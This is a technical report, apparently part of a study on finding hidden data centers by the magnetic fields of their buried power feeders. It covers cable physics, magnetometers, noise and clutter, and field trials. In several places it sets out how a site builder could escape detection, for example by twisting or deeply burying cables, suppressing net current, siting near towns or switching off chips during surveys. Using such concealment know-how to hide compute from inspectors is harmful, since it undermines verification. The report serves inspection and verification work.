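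The survey's results are rounded to the nearest 0.01 microtesla (10 nT). That is more than precise enough for a health study, since the European exposure guideline at the time was 100 microtesla, but someone looking for a hidden data center would care about much weaker fields. At 100 meters from a 110 kV overhead line carrying about 70 amperes, the survey lists 0.00 microtesla, which means only that the field was too weak to show at this precision. For buried cables, the readings support the inverse-square law out to about 30 meters, so the values of 2 to 3 nT at 100 meters are extrapolations.

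### Twisted and armored cables

Submarine cables for offshore wind farms have three conductors twisted together, even at high voltage, inside an armor of steel wires. Wind farm owners have to predict how their cables will affect marine life, so del-Pino-López and colleagues measured the field of one such cable to test a three-dimensional computer model.

A test in a factory in Halden, Norway, measured the magnetic field of a 132 kV cable hung 1.24 meters above the floor, with 745 amperes at 50 hertz in each phase. Readings were taken along four lines at different heights and distances, with a meter that could resolve 0.01 microtesla, first with the cable's lead sheaths earthed at one end and then at both. With both ends earthed, 187 amperes flowed in each sheath, compared with 186.3 in a model of the cable. Most of the measured fields agreed with the model to within 20%. The disagreement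 grew with distance, partly because the field far from the cable was close to the smallest value the meter could show.

The model gives these fields for the same cable at 890 amperes per phase. The right-hand column shows the fields calculated with the previous section's triangle formula for straight conductors of the same size without armor or sheaths.

| Distance from cable axis | Model | Straight conductors |
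|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5,040 nT | 20,000 nT |
| 2 m | 334 nT | 5,000 nT |
| 3 m | 27 nT | 2,200 nT |
| 4 m | 2.3 nT | 1,300 nT |
| 5 m | 0.25 nT | 800 nT |

At 1 meter the real design reduces the field by a factor of four, and at 5 meters by more than three thousand. Twisting causes most of the difference at the larger distances. Each conductor makes a full turn around the cable's axis every 2.8 meters, so the stretch that brings it slightly closer to the instrument soon gives way to one that takes it further away. From a few meters off, the instrument is at nearly the same distance from several such stretches, and their contributions cancel. For a uniform twist, theory predicts that the distant field is proportional to

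e^(−2πr/p) / √r

where p is the length of one full turn. With p at 2.8 meters, the field should fall roughly tenfold with each extra meter. The model's values fall by factors of 9 to 13 per meter beyond 2 meters, which is close. If the same law continued to 10 meters, the field there would be about two millionths of a nanotesla.

At 745 amperes, the modeled field drops below the meter's resolution a little more than 3 meters from the cable, so the measurements cannot confirm the modeled value at 5 meters. That value is plausible because it follows from geometry, but even slightly uneven twisting or unequal currents would make the field stronger than that of an ideal cable.

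The armor's steel wires weaken the field further by diverting part of it. del-Pino-López and colleagues modeled several kinds of armor on a 220 kV cable. Compared with the same cable without armor, steel wires alternating with plastic ones reduced the field by a factor of 1.4, a full layer of steel wires by 2, and two layers by 2.7. Nonmagnetic steel made almost no difference. In the model of the 132 kV cable, winding the armor wires in the opposite direction to the conductors, rather than the same direction, roughly halved the field.

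Armor also makes the current harder to infer from the field, because the magnetic response of steel varies with field strength. In the model, increasing the current 22-fold, from 40 to 890 amperes, increases the field at 1 meter only 17-fold.

A builder could bury such a cable on land. If it carried the 219 amperes of the 50 MW feeder, its own field would be around 1.5 microtesla at 1 meter but only about 0.07 nT at 5 meters. An aircraft could not detect that field, and neither could a person on the surface if the cable lay 10 meters down. However, neither twisting nor steel armor weakens the field of a net current, so that field is almost the only one left to detect from a twisted feeder.

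### Measured net currents

The phase currents in the Halden test were slightly unequal, which caused the small net current in the armor mentioned earlier, less than 3 amperes. If 3 amperes left the cable and returned by a distant path, the field at 5 meters would be

B = 0.2 × 3 / 5 = 0.12 microtesla

or 120 nT. This is nearly 500 times the 0.25 nT that the twisted conductors produce at that distance in the model. Beyond about 2 meters the net current would produce the stronger field of the two.

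But the cable as a whole probably did not carry a net current that large. At 3 meters, 3 amperes would have produced 200 nT, while the most distant readings were about 10 nT, which corresponds to a net current of 0.15 amperes at that distance. So most of the armor current must have returned through the sheaths or conductors of the same cable, which canceled its field. A laboratory circuit also has fewer earth connections than a feeder in service, so the test is little guide to how much of a feeder's current would return through the ground.

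The best measurements of net current come from local networks. EMFs.info's *Low voltage distribution* reports studies by National Grid, the British transmission company, on underground circuits in urban areas. The average net current was 3.6 amperes where the circuits left the substation, or 15% of the current in the neutral conductor. Almost every low-voltage circuit in Britain has some net current because the neutral is connected to earth at many points. A net current of 4 amperes typically produces a field of 0.5 microtesla directly above the cable and 0.04 microtesla at 20 meters.

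Net currents in low-voltage mains cables can produce high magnetic fields inside houses. A UK government study of 102 homes with exposures of at least 0.2 microtesla attributed 16% of the high exposures to these currents, often where the home had a short front garden or none. High-voltage overhead lines accounted for 20%. Because these homes had unusually high fields, the percentages can't be applied to an average street.

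According to EMFs.info, the net current in the sheath of 11 kV cables varies too much to predict accurately. The typical fields in the table above correspond to a net current of about 5.5 amperes, more than twice the 2.2 amperes that a 1% net current would be on the 50 MW feeder at 132 kV. The average net current in low-voltage cables is also above 2.2 amperes, according to the National Grid figure. So the part of the feeder's field that reaches furthest may be weaker than the field of an ordinary street cable.

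Detecting a hidden site depends most on the net current of a buried high-voltage cable in service, but published measurements of this current are hard to find. A utility could measure it by wrapping a flexible current sensor around all three cables together, including their sheaths. The Irish 220 kV readings allow a rough estimate of the net current.

On 6 September the field at 35 meters was 0.03 microtesla. The balanced currents alone should have produced slightly more than that, so any net current was probably a few amperes at most, or less than 1% of the load. But on 4 September, at almost the same load, the field was 0.25 microtesla, eight times as strong. In all three sets of readings from that day, the field falls off roughly as 1/r beyond 20 meters, as it would with a net current of 40 to 55 amperes, or 4 to 8% of the load.

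The explanation could be a net current in the cable or a second source nearby. The apparent net current was smallest when the cable carried the most power. In January 2013, the field along the survey line fell to 0.37 microtesla at 20 meters, rose to 0.77 at 25 meters and then fell again. A single cable cannot produce a second peak, so there was probably another cable or conductor close to the 25-meter point. The readings from 4 September may have the same cause, so fitting a 1/r curve to them could attribute a large net current to the 220 kV cable that it did not have.

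These readings are consistent with the assumed 1%, but they do not show that it is typical. The estimate also comes from a public transmission cable, whose owner, unlike the builder of a hidden feeder, had no reason to suppress its net current.

### Substations and transformers

Engineers usually measure a substation's magnetic field rather than calculate it because, according to EMFs.info, the current follows paths too complicated for calculation to be practical.

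Dearing and colleagues took readings outward from the perimeter fences of three Irish substations, starting as far as possible from the overhead lines that cross the fence. The field at the fence was 0.07 to 0.13 microtesla at the 400/220 kV substation in Dunstown and 0.05 to 0.07 microtesla at the 110 kV substation in Kilteel. Both are far below the fields directly above the buried cables. The researchers conclude that the connecting lines and cables probably influenced even these small values.

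The Dunstown readings also show that a measurement at the fence can reveal little about load. The field was 0.10 microtesla at recorded loads of both 115 MVA and 248 MVA, so most of the field at that point came from something that did not increase with the recorded load.

At Maynooth, a 220/110 kV substation, the field was about 0.1 microtesla at the fence but 0.7 microtesla 5 meters further out, and it then declined slowly to about 0.34 microtesla at 30 meters. A metal fence may have disturbed the field right beside it. The slow decline suggests a source well inside the substation or a line passing nearby. If the source were a compact object like a transformer, with a field that falls as 1/r³, it would have to sit about 90 meters behind the fence and have a magnetic moment of nearly 6 million A·m², compared with the 1,000 A·m² assumed in the earlier transformer example. Overhead lines or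 long busbars are a much more likely explanation.

Kilteel is the closest of the three in size to a small hidden site. Its recorded load was 10 to 15 MVA, about what 10,000 H100-equivalents need. In September its field fell from about 0.05 microtesla at the fence to 0.02 at 25 meters and 0.01 to 0.02 at 50 meters, where the meter was near its limit. In January, with a similar load, the field hardly declined from the fence outward and was still 0.06 microtesla at 50 meters, so some other source must have supplied much of it.

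None of these readings isolates the stray field of a transformer. A transformer with the assumed stray moment of 1,000 A·m² would produce 0.8 nT at 50 meters, and the fields around all three substations were more than ten times as strong. The moment could be several times larger without noticeably changing the survey's results. These measurements therefore do not test the calculated field of a transformer in a cavern with no overhead line beside it.

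## Sensor noise, aircraft noise and the background of other power lines

The meter in the Irish survey rounded its readings to the nearest 10 nT. The feeder of a 50 MW site produces perhaps 0.5 to 5 nT at 100 meters, so a searcher needs a better instrument. Suitable ones have existed since the 1970s. Noise from the aircraft that carries them and from other power lines in the area is usually a bigger problem than the instruments' own noise.

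Engineers state a sensor's own noise as a noise density, in picotesla per root hertz (pT/√Hz). A picotesla is a thousandth of a nanotesla. The unit includes root hertz because random noise grows with the square root of the width of the frequency band the instrument lets through.

### How magnetometers work

An induction coil is many turns of wire, often around a magnetic rod. A changing field induces a voltage in proportion to its rate of change, so a steady field produces none, and a field at 50 hertz produces fifty times the voltage of an equally strong field at 1 hertz. *Experimental Demonstration of Underground Structure Characterization Using Sensitive Magnetic Sensors* (Ganguly, 1999), a report for the US Air Force, gives a noise of about 0.1 pT/√Hz at 1 hertz for one design. Coils of this design were bulky because they had to work down to 0.001 hertz. A coil meant only for higher frequencies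 could be much smaller.

A fluxgate has a small magnetic core that a drive current saturates in alternate directions, thousands of times a second. An outside field makes the core saturate earlier in one direction than the other, and a second winding converts the difference into a voltage. Ganguly describes a fluxgate of a few cubic inches with a noise of 5 pT/√Hz at 1 hertz. Its band ended at 50 hertz, the frequency of European grids, so it would barely suit them and would miss the 60 hertz fundamental of American grids.

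Optically pumped magnetometers contain a cell of metal vapor, usually rubidium or cesium. Laser light aligns the spins of the atoms, which then precess around the magnetic field at a rate proportional to its strength, about 350,000 turns a second for rubidium-87 in the Earth's field. In the designs most useful outdoors, this rate gives the total strength of the field but not its direction. Several compact ones appeared in 2026:

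- *Magnetic characterization of electronic components for portable atomic sensors* (2026) reports 1.98 pT/√Hz between 5 and 100 hertz, inside a magnetic shield.
- Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and vectorization of a Mz-type optically-pumped Rubidium magnetometer*, reached 22.9 pT/√Hz with a bandwidth of 123 hertz.
- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Portable Single-Beam Atomic Total-Field Magnetometer for Stand-off Magnetic Sensing*, built a handheld sensor with about 21 pT/√Hz. Its band ends at 30 hertz, so it would need changes before it could measure grid current.

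A superconducting quantum interference device (SQUID) is a superconducting ring with one or two weak links. Its voltage rises and falls periodically as the magnetic flux through the ring changes, and the electronics can track changes as small as a tiny fraction of one period. The ring has to stay extremely cold. *Oceanographic ELF Electromagnetic Investigations at APL*, by Ko, Giannini and Herchenroeder, describes sensors cooled by liquid helium that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used in the 1970s. The sensors had a noise level of 0.01 pT/√Hz and worked from 1 to 100 Hz.

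Diamond sensors use a defect in which a nitrogen atom sits beside a gap in the crystal, as PRISMA++'s *Diamond magnetometers can open a new window into heart activity* (2026) explains. The defects glow red under a green laser, and the glow dims at certain microwave frequencies, which shift with the magnetic field. These sensors work at room temperature and can measure the field's direction, but SciTechDaily's *A Diamond Smaller Than a Grain of Rice Could Transform Heart Monitoring* notes that superconducting and optically pumped sensors remain more sensitive. *Who Let the Diamonds Out?* (2025) describes a diamond sensor that flew on a drone and was somewhat sensitive to vibration.

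| Sensor | Source | Noise density | Size | Use in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction coil | Ganguly | 0.1 pT/√Hz at 1 Hz | Bulky | On a tow cable; responds strongly to rotation |
| Induction coil, for use at sea | Ko and colleagues | 0.5 pT/√Hz, 0.5–1,200 Hz | 1 m across | Too large for a small drone |
| Fluxgate | Ganguly | 5 pT/√Hz at 1 Hz | A few cubic inches | Light, but responds to rotation |
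| Optically pumped | *Magnetic characterization of electronic components for portable atomic sensors* | 1.98 pT/√Hz, 5–100 Hz | 28 × 32 × 125 mm | Light and little affected by rotation |
| Optically pumped | Su and colleagues | 22.9 pT/√Hz, up to 123 Hz | – | Little affected by rotation |
| Superconducting | Ko and colleagues | 0.01 pT/√Hz, 1–100 Hz | Sensor plus helium flask | Difficult: needs cooling and responds to rotation |
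| Diamond | *Who Let the Diamonds Out?* | Higher than for superconducting or optically pumped sensors | Fits a small drone | Flown, with some vibration noise |

The figures for coil, fluxgate and superconducting sensors are decades old, so current instruments may well be better. The older instruments were already sensitive enough to measure these fields.

### What averaging does to the noise

A sensor's random noise is spread over many frequencies, while the feeder's field is concentrated at 50 or 60 hertz and a few harmonics. A searcher can multiply the recorded signal by a wave at the grid frequency and average the result. An average over T seconds keeps a band only about 1/T hertz wide, so the remaining noise is roughly

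noise = N / √T

where N is the noise density. Take a sensor with 0.05 pT/√Hz, between the coil and the superconducting sensor in the table. After one second the noise is 0.05 pT, and after 100 seconds it is 0.005 pT. A signal of 1 nT is 20,000 times as strong as the one-second noise. Even the balanced part of the 50 MW feeder's field at 1 kilometer, about 5 pT, is 100 times as strong.

Su and colleagues' optically pumped sensor would have 23 pT of noise after one second. A 1 nT signal is still more than 40 times that.

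An aircraft flying at 30 meters per second, 50 meters above a cable, has only about three seconds to average the signal while it crosses the strongest part of the field. This is long enough for any of these sensors to detect several nanotesla. A sensor on the ground can average for hours, but the grid frequency drifts by a few hundredths of a hertz, which is more than the width of a 100-second filter. The filter therefore has to track the grid frequency, using a reference signal that can come from a wall socket on the same grid.

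Ko and colleagues showed in 1975 that such weak fields are measurable outdoors. A ship towed a source of alternating current past the island of St. Croix, and coils on a bluff about 900 meters away recorded a peak of about 2 pT (0.002 nT) at 8.5 hertz, using a filter 0.1 hertz wide. No power grid runs at 8.5 hertz, so the test did not have to separate its signal from grid fields at the same frequency, as a search for a feeder must.

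### Natural noise

Low-frequency magnetic noise also has natural sources. Below about 5 hertz, according to Ko and colleagues, most of it comes from disturbances in the magnetosphere, the region of space dominated by the Earth's magnetic field. Lightning dominates above 5 hertz. Strikes around the world excite standing waves between the ground and the upper atmosphere, called Schumann resonances, which are strongest between 5 and 50 hertz.

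Natural noise near the grid frequency is usually below 1 pT/√Hz, so one second of averaging would leave no more than about 0.001 nT. A nearby thunderstorm can produce much more noise, but a searcher can wait for it to pass.

The background seems to have grown at higher frequencies. In *Magnetic Field Noise in the Ultra-low Frequency (ULF) Band and Historical Comparisons*, Zhou, Synder and colleagues compared recordings from active coal mines with measurements from the early 1980s. Average noise between 270 and 5,970 hertz was 20 to 30 decibels higher, a factor of about 10 to 30. Many of the noisy places had no active mining equipment. One possible explanation is the growth of the power grid in the eastern United States, which is consistent with noise at a western mine remaining at the old level. Zhou and colleagues also consider solar and ionospheric causes. *Measurement of Ambient Magnetic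 Field Noise for Through-the-Earth (TTE) Communications* (2024) also reports a substantial increase.

The noise in the newer recordings, made on the surface above various mines, was 0.4 to 3.1 pT/√Hz at 1 kilohertz. Noise at this level would not hide a nanotesla signal, but a feeder's higher harmonics may be hundreds of times weaker than its main field, so they would be the first part of the signal to disappear.

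### Motors, wiring and vibration

A coil, fluxgate or superconducting sensor measures the field along one axis, so its reading changes whenever it turns in the Earth's field. A tilt of a thousandth of a degree can change the reading by 0.9 nT. The filter at the grid frequency removes the effect of slow tilts, but not of vibration at that frequency. If the tip of a one-meter boom moves up and down by 20 micrometers 50 times a second and tilts the sensor with it, the false signal is about 1 nT at the frequency of a 50 Hz grid. A shaft turning at 3,000 revolutions per minute, or a two-bladed rotor at 1,500, can cause such a vibration.

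Sensor motion also causes noise for searchers on foot. Farstad, Fisher and colleagues (1973), in *Development and Testing of an Electromagnetic Location System*, tried to find trapped miners by the magnetic field of a small transmitter. They ruled out the lowest frequencies partly because an earlier 25-hertz set had largely failed, as its receiving coil picked up noise when it moved in the Earth's field. A searcher on the ground can reduce this noise by putting the coil down before taking a reading.

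Total-field sensors avoid most of this noise, because the strength of the Earth's field stays the same when the sensor turns. For other types of sensor, Ganguly suggests measuring three perpendicular components of the field and adding their squares to get an equivalent effect. If the axes are a thousandth of a radian away from perpendicular, roughly a thousandth of the false signal from vibration remains.

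A total-field sensor, however, responds to a weak alternating field only through the component along the Earth's field. Directly above a north–south cable, the field of a net current points east or west, almost at right angles to the Earth's field, so the sensor barely responds. It responds more strongly a little to either side, where part of the cable's field is vertical. A survey could therefore show two peaks with a dip right above the cable.

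The aircraft also produces a magnetic field. *Scalar and Vector Airborne Platform Calibration Using Quantum and Classical Magnetometers* (2026) assumes in its simulations that a small drone's field is typically 40 to 150 nT. Most of this field changes only as the aircraft turns, and survey crews remove it with Tolles-Lawson calibration. They fly a set of maneuvers, fit a model of the aircraft's permanent and induced magnetism to the readings, and then subtract the model's predictions. According to *Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026), this calibration doesn't correct for the fields of electrical systems that switch on and off during the flight.

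Currents that fluctuate near the grid frequency interfere most with the measurement. If a drone's battery leads carry 50 amperes and lie 1 centimeter apart, they produce a steady field of 100 nT at a distance of 1 meter, which the filter removes. But if the current fluctuates by 1% at 50 hertz, the filter lets through 1 nT, about as much as the feeder might produce.

The simplest way to reduce noise from the aircraft is to move the sensor farther from it. The aircraft's stray field falls roughly as 1/r³, so increasing the distance from 2 meters to 11 meters weakens the field by a factor of more than 150. Farstad and colleagues tried this with helicopters above a coal mine, trying to detect transmitters at 2,010 and 3,030 hertz. With the antenna on the skids of a piston-engined Enstrom, the background noise rose by 60 decibels, a factor of 1,000, when the engine and alternator started, and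 the signal disappeared. An antenna on an 11-meter tether barely picked up the signal. With the same tether on a turbine-powered Bell, the crew could clearly detect the signal while flying at 25 miles per hour.

The improvement probably would not carry over to a search for a feeder. The Enstrom produced strong noise harmonics up to about 1,800 hertz, but the Bell's reached only about 800, which left the transmitter frequencies clear. Grid current, at 50 or 60 hertz, falls inside the noisy band of both helicopters. Towing also does not reduce the sensor's swinging and shaking. In the Enstrom test, the noise fell when the helicopter hovered, which suggested that the antenna's motion had caused part of it.

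### Other power lines at the same frequency

The currents in all the lines on a synchronized grid alternate at the same frequency. Averaging for an hour measures their combined field very precisely but doesn't show how much of it comes from each line. Real but unwanted signal from other sources is called clutter.

One example is the overhead line in Zaffanella's primer, which carries 500 amperes per phase and a net current of 20 amperes. The table compares its field with that of the 50 MW feeder at 132 kV, whose net current is again taken as 1%. All the values are calculated, and those for the net currents assume a ground resistivity of 100 Ω·m.

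| Source | Field from balanced currents | Field from net current |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead line at 1 km | 1.1 nT | 3.5 nT |
| Overhead line at 3 km | 0.1 nT | 0.5 nT |
| Overhead line at 10 km | about 0.01 nT or less | 0.04 nT |
| Buried feeder at 100 m | 0.54 nT | 4.4 nT |

At 1 kilometer, the overhead line produces about as strong a field as the feeder does at 100 meters. At 3 kilometers, the line's field still matches the balanced part of the feeder's field, which is nearly all that remains if the builder has suppressed the net current. In granite, the line's net current would produce about 1.3 nT at 3 kilometers, and a better-balanced line would produce less.

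Street cables are a more common source of clutter. A cable carrying the average net current that National Grid found in urban circuits produces about 7 nT at 100 meters, more than the feeder does.

The magnetic background also changes with other people's use of electricity, so a map of it made one day may be wrong the next. Farstad and colleagues found weaker harmonics between 500 and 1,000 hertz when a Pennsylvania mine that converted its supply to direct current at the surface was idle. They attributed the drop to the lighter load on nearby power lines.

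Detection is much easier in remote areas. Adams, Bensema and Tomoeda (1974), in *Surface Magnetic Field Noise Measurements at Geneva Mine*, measured the noise on a mountain in Utah with no power lines within several miles. A builder might choose such a place for a cavern, but any feeder to it would be the only strong source at the grid frequency for miles. A builder worried about magnetic detection may do better near a town or a factory.

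The searcher can also use changes in the field with position to distinguish a feeder from distant power lines. The field of a line 3 kilometers away hardly changes over a hundred meters, while the field of a shallow cable rises and falls sharply as the sensor crosses it. An aircraft 50 meters above the feeder would record a peak of several nanotesla on a nearly flat background. A twisted or deeply buried feeder with little net current is harder to identify, as is any feeder that runs beside other cables.

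### Separating the feeder from the clutter

A gradiometer subtracts the readings of two sensors a fixed distance apart. The field of a distant source changes little between the sensors, so most of it cancels. With the sensors 100 and 110 meters from the feeder, the balanced part of the feeder's field differs by 0.094 nT between them, while the 0.5 nT field of the overhead line 3 kilometers away differs by only about 0.003 nT. The two fields are about equally strong before subtraction, but afterwards the feeder's is almost 30 times as strong. This improvement is roughly the ratio of the distances to the two sources.

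The same ratio is a disadvantage when an interfering source is close. A gradiometer removes little of the field of a cable as near as the feeder, and it makes the field of the aircraft's own motors more prominent. It does cancel the noise from vibration that tilts both sensors together, if their axes are parallel.

Subtraction also makes sensor noise important again. Two sensors with 22.9 pT/√Hz have a combined noise of 32 pT after one second, about a third of the 94 pT difference above. Compact gradiometers, which suit nearby sources such as the heart, do worse. *A compact unshielded optically-pumped magnetic gradiometer* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a noise of about 5 pT/cm/√Hz between 1 and 100 Hz. At 100 meters, the field of the feeder's net current changes by only 0.44 pT/cm, so this gradiometer would need about two minutes of averaging just to bring its noise down to the level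 of the signal. For the balanced part alone, it would need more than half an hour.

The two sensors never match exactly. Ye and colleagues measured a common-mode rejection ratio of 1,200 at 1 hertz, so a uniform field of 1 nT would leave a false difference of 0.0008 nT between them. If the ratio were as good at 50 hertz, the mismatch would matter little compared with the clutter from nearby cables.

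Ko and colleagues used reference sensors on a larger scale. They placed superconducting magnetometers several hundred meters apart on St. Croix and subtracted a distant one's reading from that of the one nearest their source. This removed much of the lightning noise, which is nearly uniform over such distances. The cancellation got worse as the separation increased and when the geology differed between the sites. Filters that combined several reference channels with adjustable weights gained a few more decibels.

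Noise from other power lines is less uniform than lightning noise. One reference channel with the right weight can cancel the field of one line, but if five lines carry independently changing loads, the searcher needs roughly five independent channels. The reference sensor must also be far enough from the feeder to pick up little of its field, which is difficult when the field falls only as 1/r. A reference 500 meters from the feeder would measure about a fifth of the net-current field that a sensor at 100 meters measures, and subtraction would remove about a fifth of the signal.

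With an array of many sensors on the ground and a utility's map of its lines, an analyst could fit a current to each known line and look for a field that those currents don't explain. The remaining field would include contributions from unmapped cables and from net currents that return through pipes or other paths missing from the map. The array also needs more independent measurements than there are unknown currents, which limits the method in towns.

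The searcher can also record the grid voltage at a socket and measure the magnetic field's phase relative to it. If two lines carry currents with different phases, a change in phase along the survey route can show that a new source has begun to contribute. Phase alone cannot separate the sources, because two waves of the same frequency add up to a single wave. If the averaging is long enough, the comparison also rejects signals that aren't locked to the grid, such as those from a helicopter's rotor.

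A generator that is not connected to the grid runs at a slightly different frequency than the grid. If the difference is 0.05 hertz, a few minutes of averaging can separate the generator's field from all the background fields produced by the grid. This would make an off-grid site easier to distinguish from its surroundings, although its short cables deep in the rock might produce too weak a field to measure at the surface.

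### Claims for long-range quantum sensors

In April 2026 the New York Post reported that the CIA had found an American airman in southern Iran with a device called Ghost Murmur. It supposedly used "long-range quantum magnetometry" to detect his heartbeat and artificial intelligence to isolate the signal. Physicists interviewed for Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?* did not believe the claim. John Wikswo of Vanderbilt University, who has measured the heart's magnetic field since the 1970s, said the field is barely detectable 10 centimeters from the source and a thousand times weaker at 1 meter. At 1 kilometer it would be about a trillionth as strong as at 10 centimeters.

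Averaging cannot make up for the weakening of the signal with distance. If the heart's field at 10 centimeters is 50 pT, a typical peak value, a superconducting sensor with 0.01 pT/√Hz would need over a billion years to average its own noise down to the signal level at 1 kilometer. Chad Orzel of Union College also pointed out that there would be clutter, including the heartbeats of sheep, dogs and jackrabbits. The airman carried a survival beacon, and Orzel suspected that the story was a joke on a reporter or deliberate disinformation.

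PRISMA++ reported in September 2026 that three German diamond sensor systems had recorded the heart's magnetic field. The one from Mainz can sit directly against the skin, according to SciTechDaily. *Ghost Murmur* (2026), an article on Military.com, notes that a more portable sensor solves neither the rapid decay of the signal nor the background noise.

The decay of the field with distance is a much smaller problem for a feeder than for a heart, because a feeder is a long line carrying hundreds of amperes. Its net current would produce about 0.4 nT at 1 kilometer, trillions of times the field of a heart at that distance. The background is a bigger problem, because other power lines share the feeder's frequency and their fields may be stronger. A quieter sensor doesn't remove this background, since it measures the fields of the other lines more precisely too.

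Chávez and Yao (2026), in *Quantum’s Quietest Branch*, also reject the heartbeat story but argue that quantum magnetometers are ready for military use, including navigation without GPS and mapping underground areas. Magnetic mapping usually records how rock and steel distort the Earth's steady field. Successful mapping would show that the sensors can survive outside the laboratory, but would not test whether they can pick out one power cable among many.

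## Field trials with known sources

Builders and utility crews look for buried power cables by their magnetic fields every day. Researchers have tried the same with sensor arrays, drones and helicopters, nearly always with a source whose position they knew, so that they could check the results. Such trials show how accurately a method locates a source, but they are a poorer guide to how often a search of unknown ground would succeed, because the searchers already know that a source exists and roughly where it is.

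### Cable locators

The usual tool is a cable locator, a hand-held receiver with coils that sounds a tone near a buried conductor. *Advances in electromagnetic techniques for subsurface infrastructure detection* (Afrasiabi, Rahimzadeh and Keshavarzi, 2025) describes locators as among the most common instruments for this work and cites a figure of over 4 million kilometers of buried utilities in the United Kingdom. That is about 16 kilometers of pipe and cable per square kilometer, though only part of it carries electricity.

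In passive mode, the locator responds to the field of the grid current itself. *Cable and Pipe Locators*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes the procedure. The operator sets the alarm threshold at a spot where a cable is unlikely, then walks a grid while sweeping the receiver from side to side. The operator paints a mark where the tone is loudest, then finds the next maximum a little further along, following the cable across the site. The coils respond only to cables at a suitable angle to them, so the operator has to walk the grid in both directions. With the typical spacing of 1.5 meters, one hectare takes about 13 kilometers of walking. Most locators store no data, so the paint marks show the cable's route but there is no record of field strengths.

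The tone depends on current. Radiodetection's *Using Power mode to locate power cables*, from a maker of locators, warns that a cable must be live and also have a load connected. A street-lighting cable is live in the daytime but carries no current, and crews dig into such cables because the locator was silent. A locator manual on the website ManualsHive lists other cables that passive mode can miss:

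- cables to buildings that are using little or no electricity
- capped and disused cables
- direct-current cables
- a few high-voltage cables whose phases are well balanced
- any cable more than 3 meters down.

A builder could arrange the last three on purpose. The operator of a hidden site could also switch off the chips during a survey, leaving only the small current that flows into a live cable's insulation.

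The 3-meter limit applies to an inexpensive tool made for street cables. Three meters above the 50 MW feeder from the earlier calculation, the balanced currents alone produce 0.6 microtesla, which any of the better magnetometers would easily detect. A locator has to pick out one cable among several under a street, which gets harder with depth because the field peaks of deeper cables are wider and overlap more.

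Locators also have an active mode, in which a transmitter induces a current in the cable at a frequency the operator chooses, either from a box on the ground or through a clamp around an exposed section. FHWA puts the depth limit for a direct method of this kind at about 3 meters in good soil, and less in dry sand or in alkaline or iron-rich soils. Dry sand probably reduces the depth because the transmitter's current has to return through the ground. In passive mode the grid supplies the current, so the soil matters much less.

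Active mode has a large advantage for an inspector with access to a substation, because a clamp on one outgoing cable would mark it with a frequency that no other cable in the area carries. A crew could then follow the cable past junctions and parallel circuits, even if the operator had switched off its load. The utility or the government would have to cooperate, and the cable would have to be shallow along its route.

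### Sensor arrays at Southampton

A group at the University of Southampton worked on a locator that would calculate a cable's position instead of sounding a tone. The work was part of Mapping the Underworld, a larger British project that aimed to map every buried pipe and cable without digging. The university describes its part as a passive array of magnetic sensors, which it planned to develop through computer modeling, small laboratory tests and then trials on working cables.

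Coils record the alternating field at several points above the ground, and a program fits a model of the cable to these measurements. The program calculates the field at each coil from initial values for the cable's position, depth and current, then adjusts those values until the calculated fields match the measured ones as closely as possible.

The depth comes from the width of the peak. Balanced currents produce a field proportional to

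1 / (x² + d²)

where x is the horizontal distance from the cable and d its depth below the sensors. The field has fallen to half its peak value at x = d. For a net current the field is proportional to the square root of this expression, and it falls to half at x = 1.73 d. An analyst who assumed balanced currents where net current dominated would therefore place the cable 73% too deep. Close to a high-voltage cable this is unlikely, but it could easily happen at the distances where an inspector might have to work.

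The first tests used a nearby cable. In *Detection and Location of Underground Power Cable using Magnetic Field Technologies*, Wang, Goddard and colleagues (2011) compared their result with readings from a hand-held meter and with the university's utility map, which put the cable 1.4 meters along their survey axis. Both supported their interpretation.

The group ran a harder test in Edinburgh. The University of Southampton's *Tony Davies High Voltage Lab invited by Prysmian to validate cable location* (2013) describes how a researcher used a portable frame with 24 search coils at road level above a working 275 kV circuit. If that circuit resembled the 220 kV one in Dublin, the coils were in a field of tens of microtesla. The field 100 meters away would be about a ten-thousandth as strong, so the Edinburgh trial could test how accurately the frame located the cable, but not how far away it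 could detect one.

The model used in the fit must also have the right number of conductors. If a second cable runs nearby and the program assumes only one, it will calculate the wrong position for the cable to account for the extra field. *Detection and location of underground cables using magnetic field measurements* (Goddard, Wang and colleagues, 2012) discusses use in cluttered places as a possible extension of the system. Almost any route between a substation and a large load would be cluttered.

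Fitting can also recover the currents, which an inspector could use to estimate a site's power. *Underground Power Cable Detection and Inspection Technology Based on Magnetic Field Sensing* reports a laboratory test in which an optimization program calculated the currents in a set of cables from the magnetic field at ground level.

### Drones beside overhead lines

Most work with drones concerns overhead power lines, because aircraft hit them. Unmanned Airspace cites a Federal Aviation Administration report that attributes roughly 5% of helicopter accidents to power lines. The wires are hard to detect with cameras or radar, but their fields are strong, so the US Army Research Laboratory developed a small sensor that measures both the electric and the magnetic field around an aircraft.

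Simple passive sensors can fail near three-phase lines, and they do not indicate which way a line runs. The Army's method solves this problem by combining the electric and magnetic fields, since neither is enough alone. Their cross product, the Poynting vector, points along the line in the direction the power flows. James (2020) reports in *Army-Developed Sensor System Helps Drones Avoid Power Lines* that the system works only while the line carries current, and that the laboratory planned to commercialize it with a New York company, Manifold Robotics. Neither account gives a detection distance or the current in a test line.

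The direction of power flow would show an inspector which end of a cable leads to the load. The method for finding it requires both the electric and magnetic fields, so it cannot work above a buried feeder, where only the magnetic field can be measured. The earthed metal sheath around a high-voltage cable keeps the electric field inside, and moist soil would block any that escaped.

For their indoor drone flights, Vasiljević and colleagues hung two parallel 6-meter wires across a room, 40 centimeters apart and about 1.5 meters above the floor. Each carried 31 amperes in the same direction, and the current returned through a third wire 5 meters away. A pilot flew a drone with four magnetometers around the pair while 13 cameras tracked its position to within a millimeter.

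The field has no component along the wires, so the cross product of readings from two magnetometers at different points gives the wires' direction. A program then found the wires' position by fitting the strength of the 50-hertz field at all four sensors, using known values for the current and the spacing of the wires.

The calculated path had the right shape but was displaced from the true one. The fit improved a lot when the researchers added the return wire to the model. So a conductor 5 meters away was enough to shift the calculated position, even beside two wires carrying a combined 62 amperes. Vasiljević and colleagues describe the overall accuracy as similar to satellite navigation with a local correction signal, which is normally accurate to within centimeters.

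They also flew with no current in the wires and one magnetometer right next to a motor cable, and the noise in the 50-hertz component rose drastically. For the main flights, they had mounted the sensors as far from the motors and power cables as the frame allowed.

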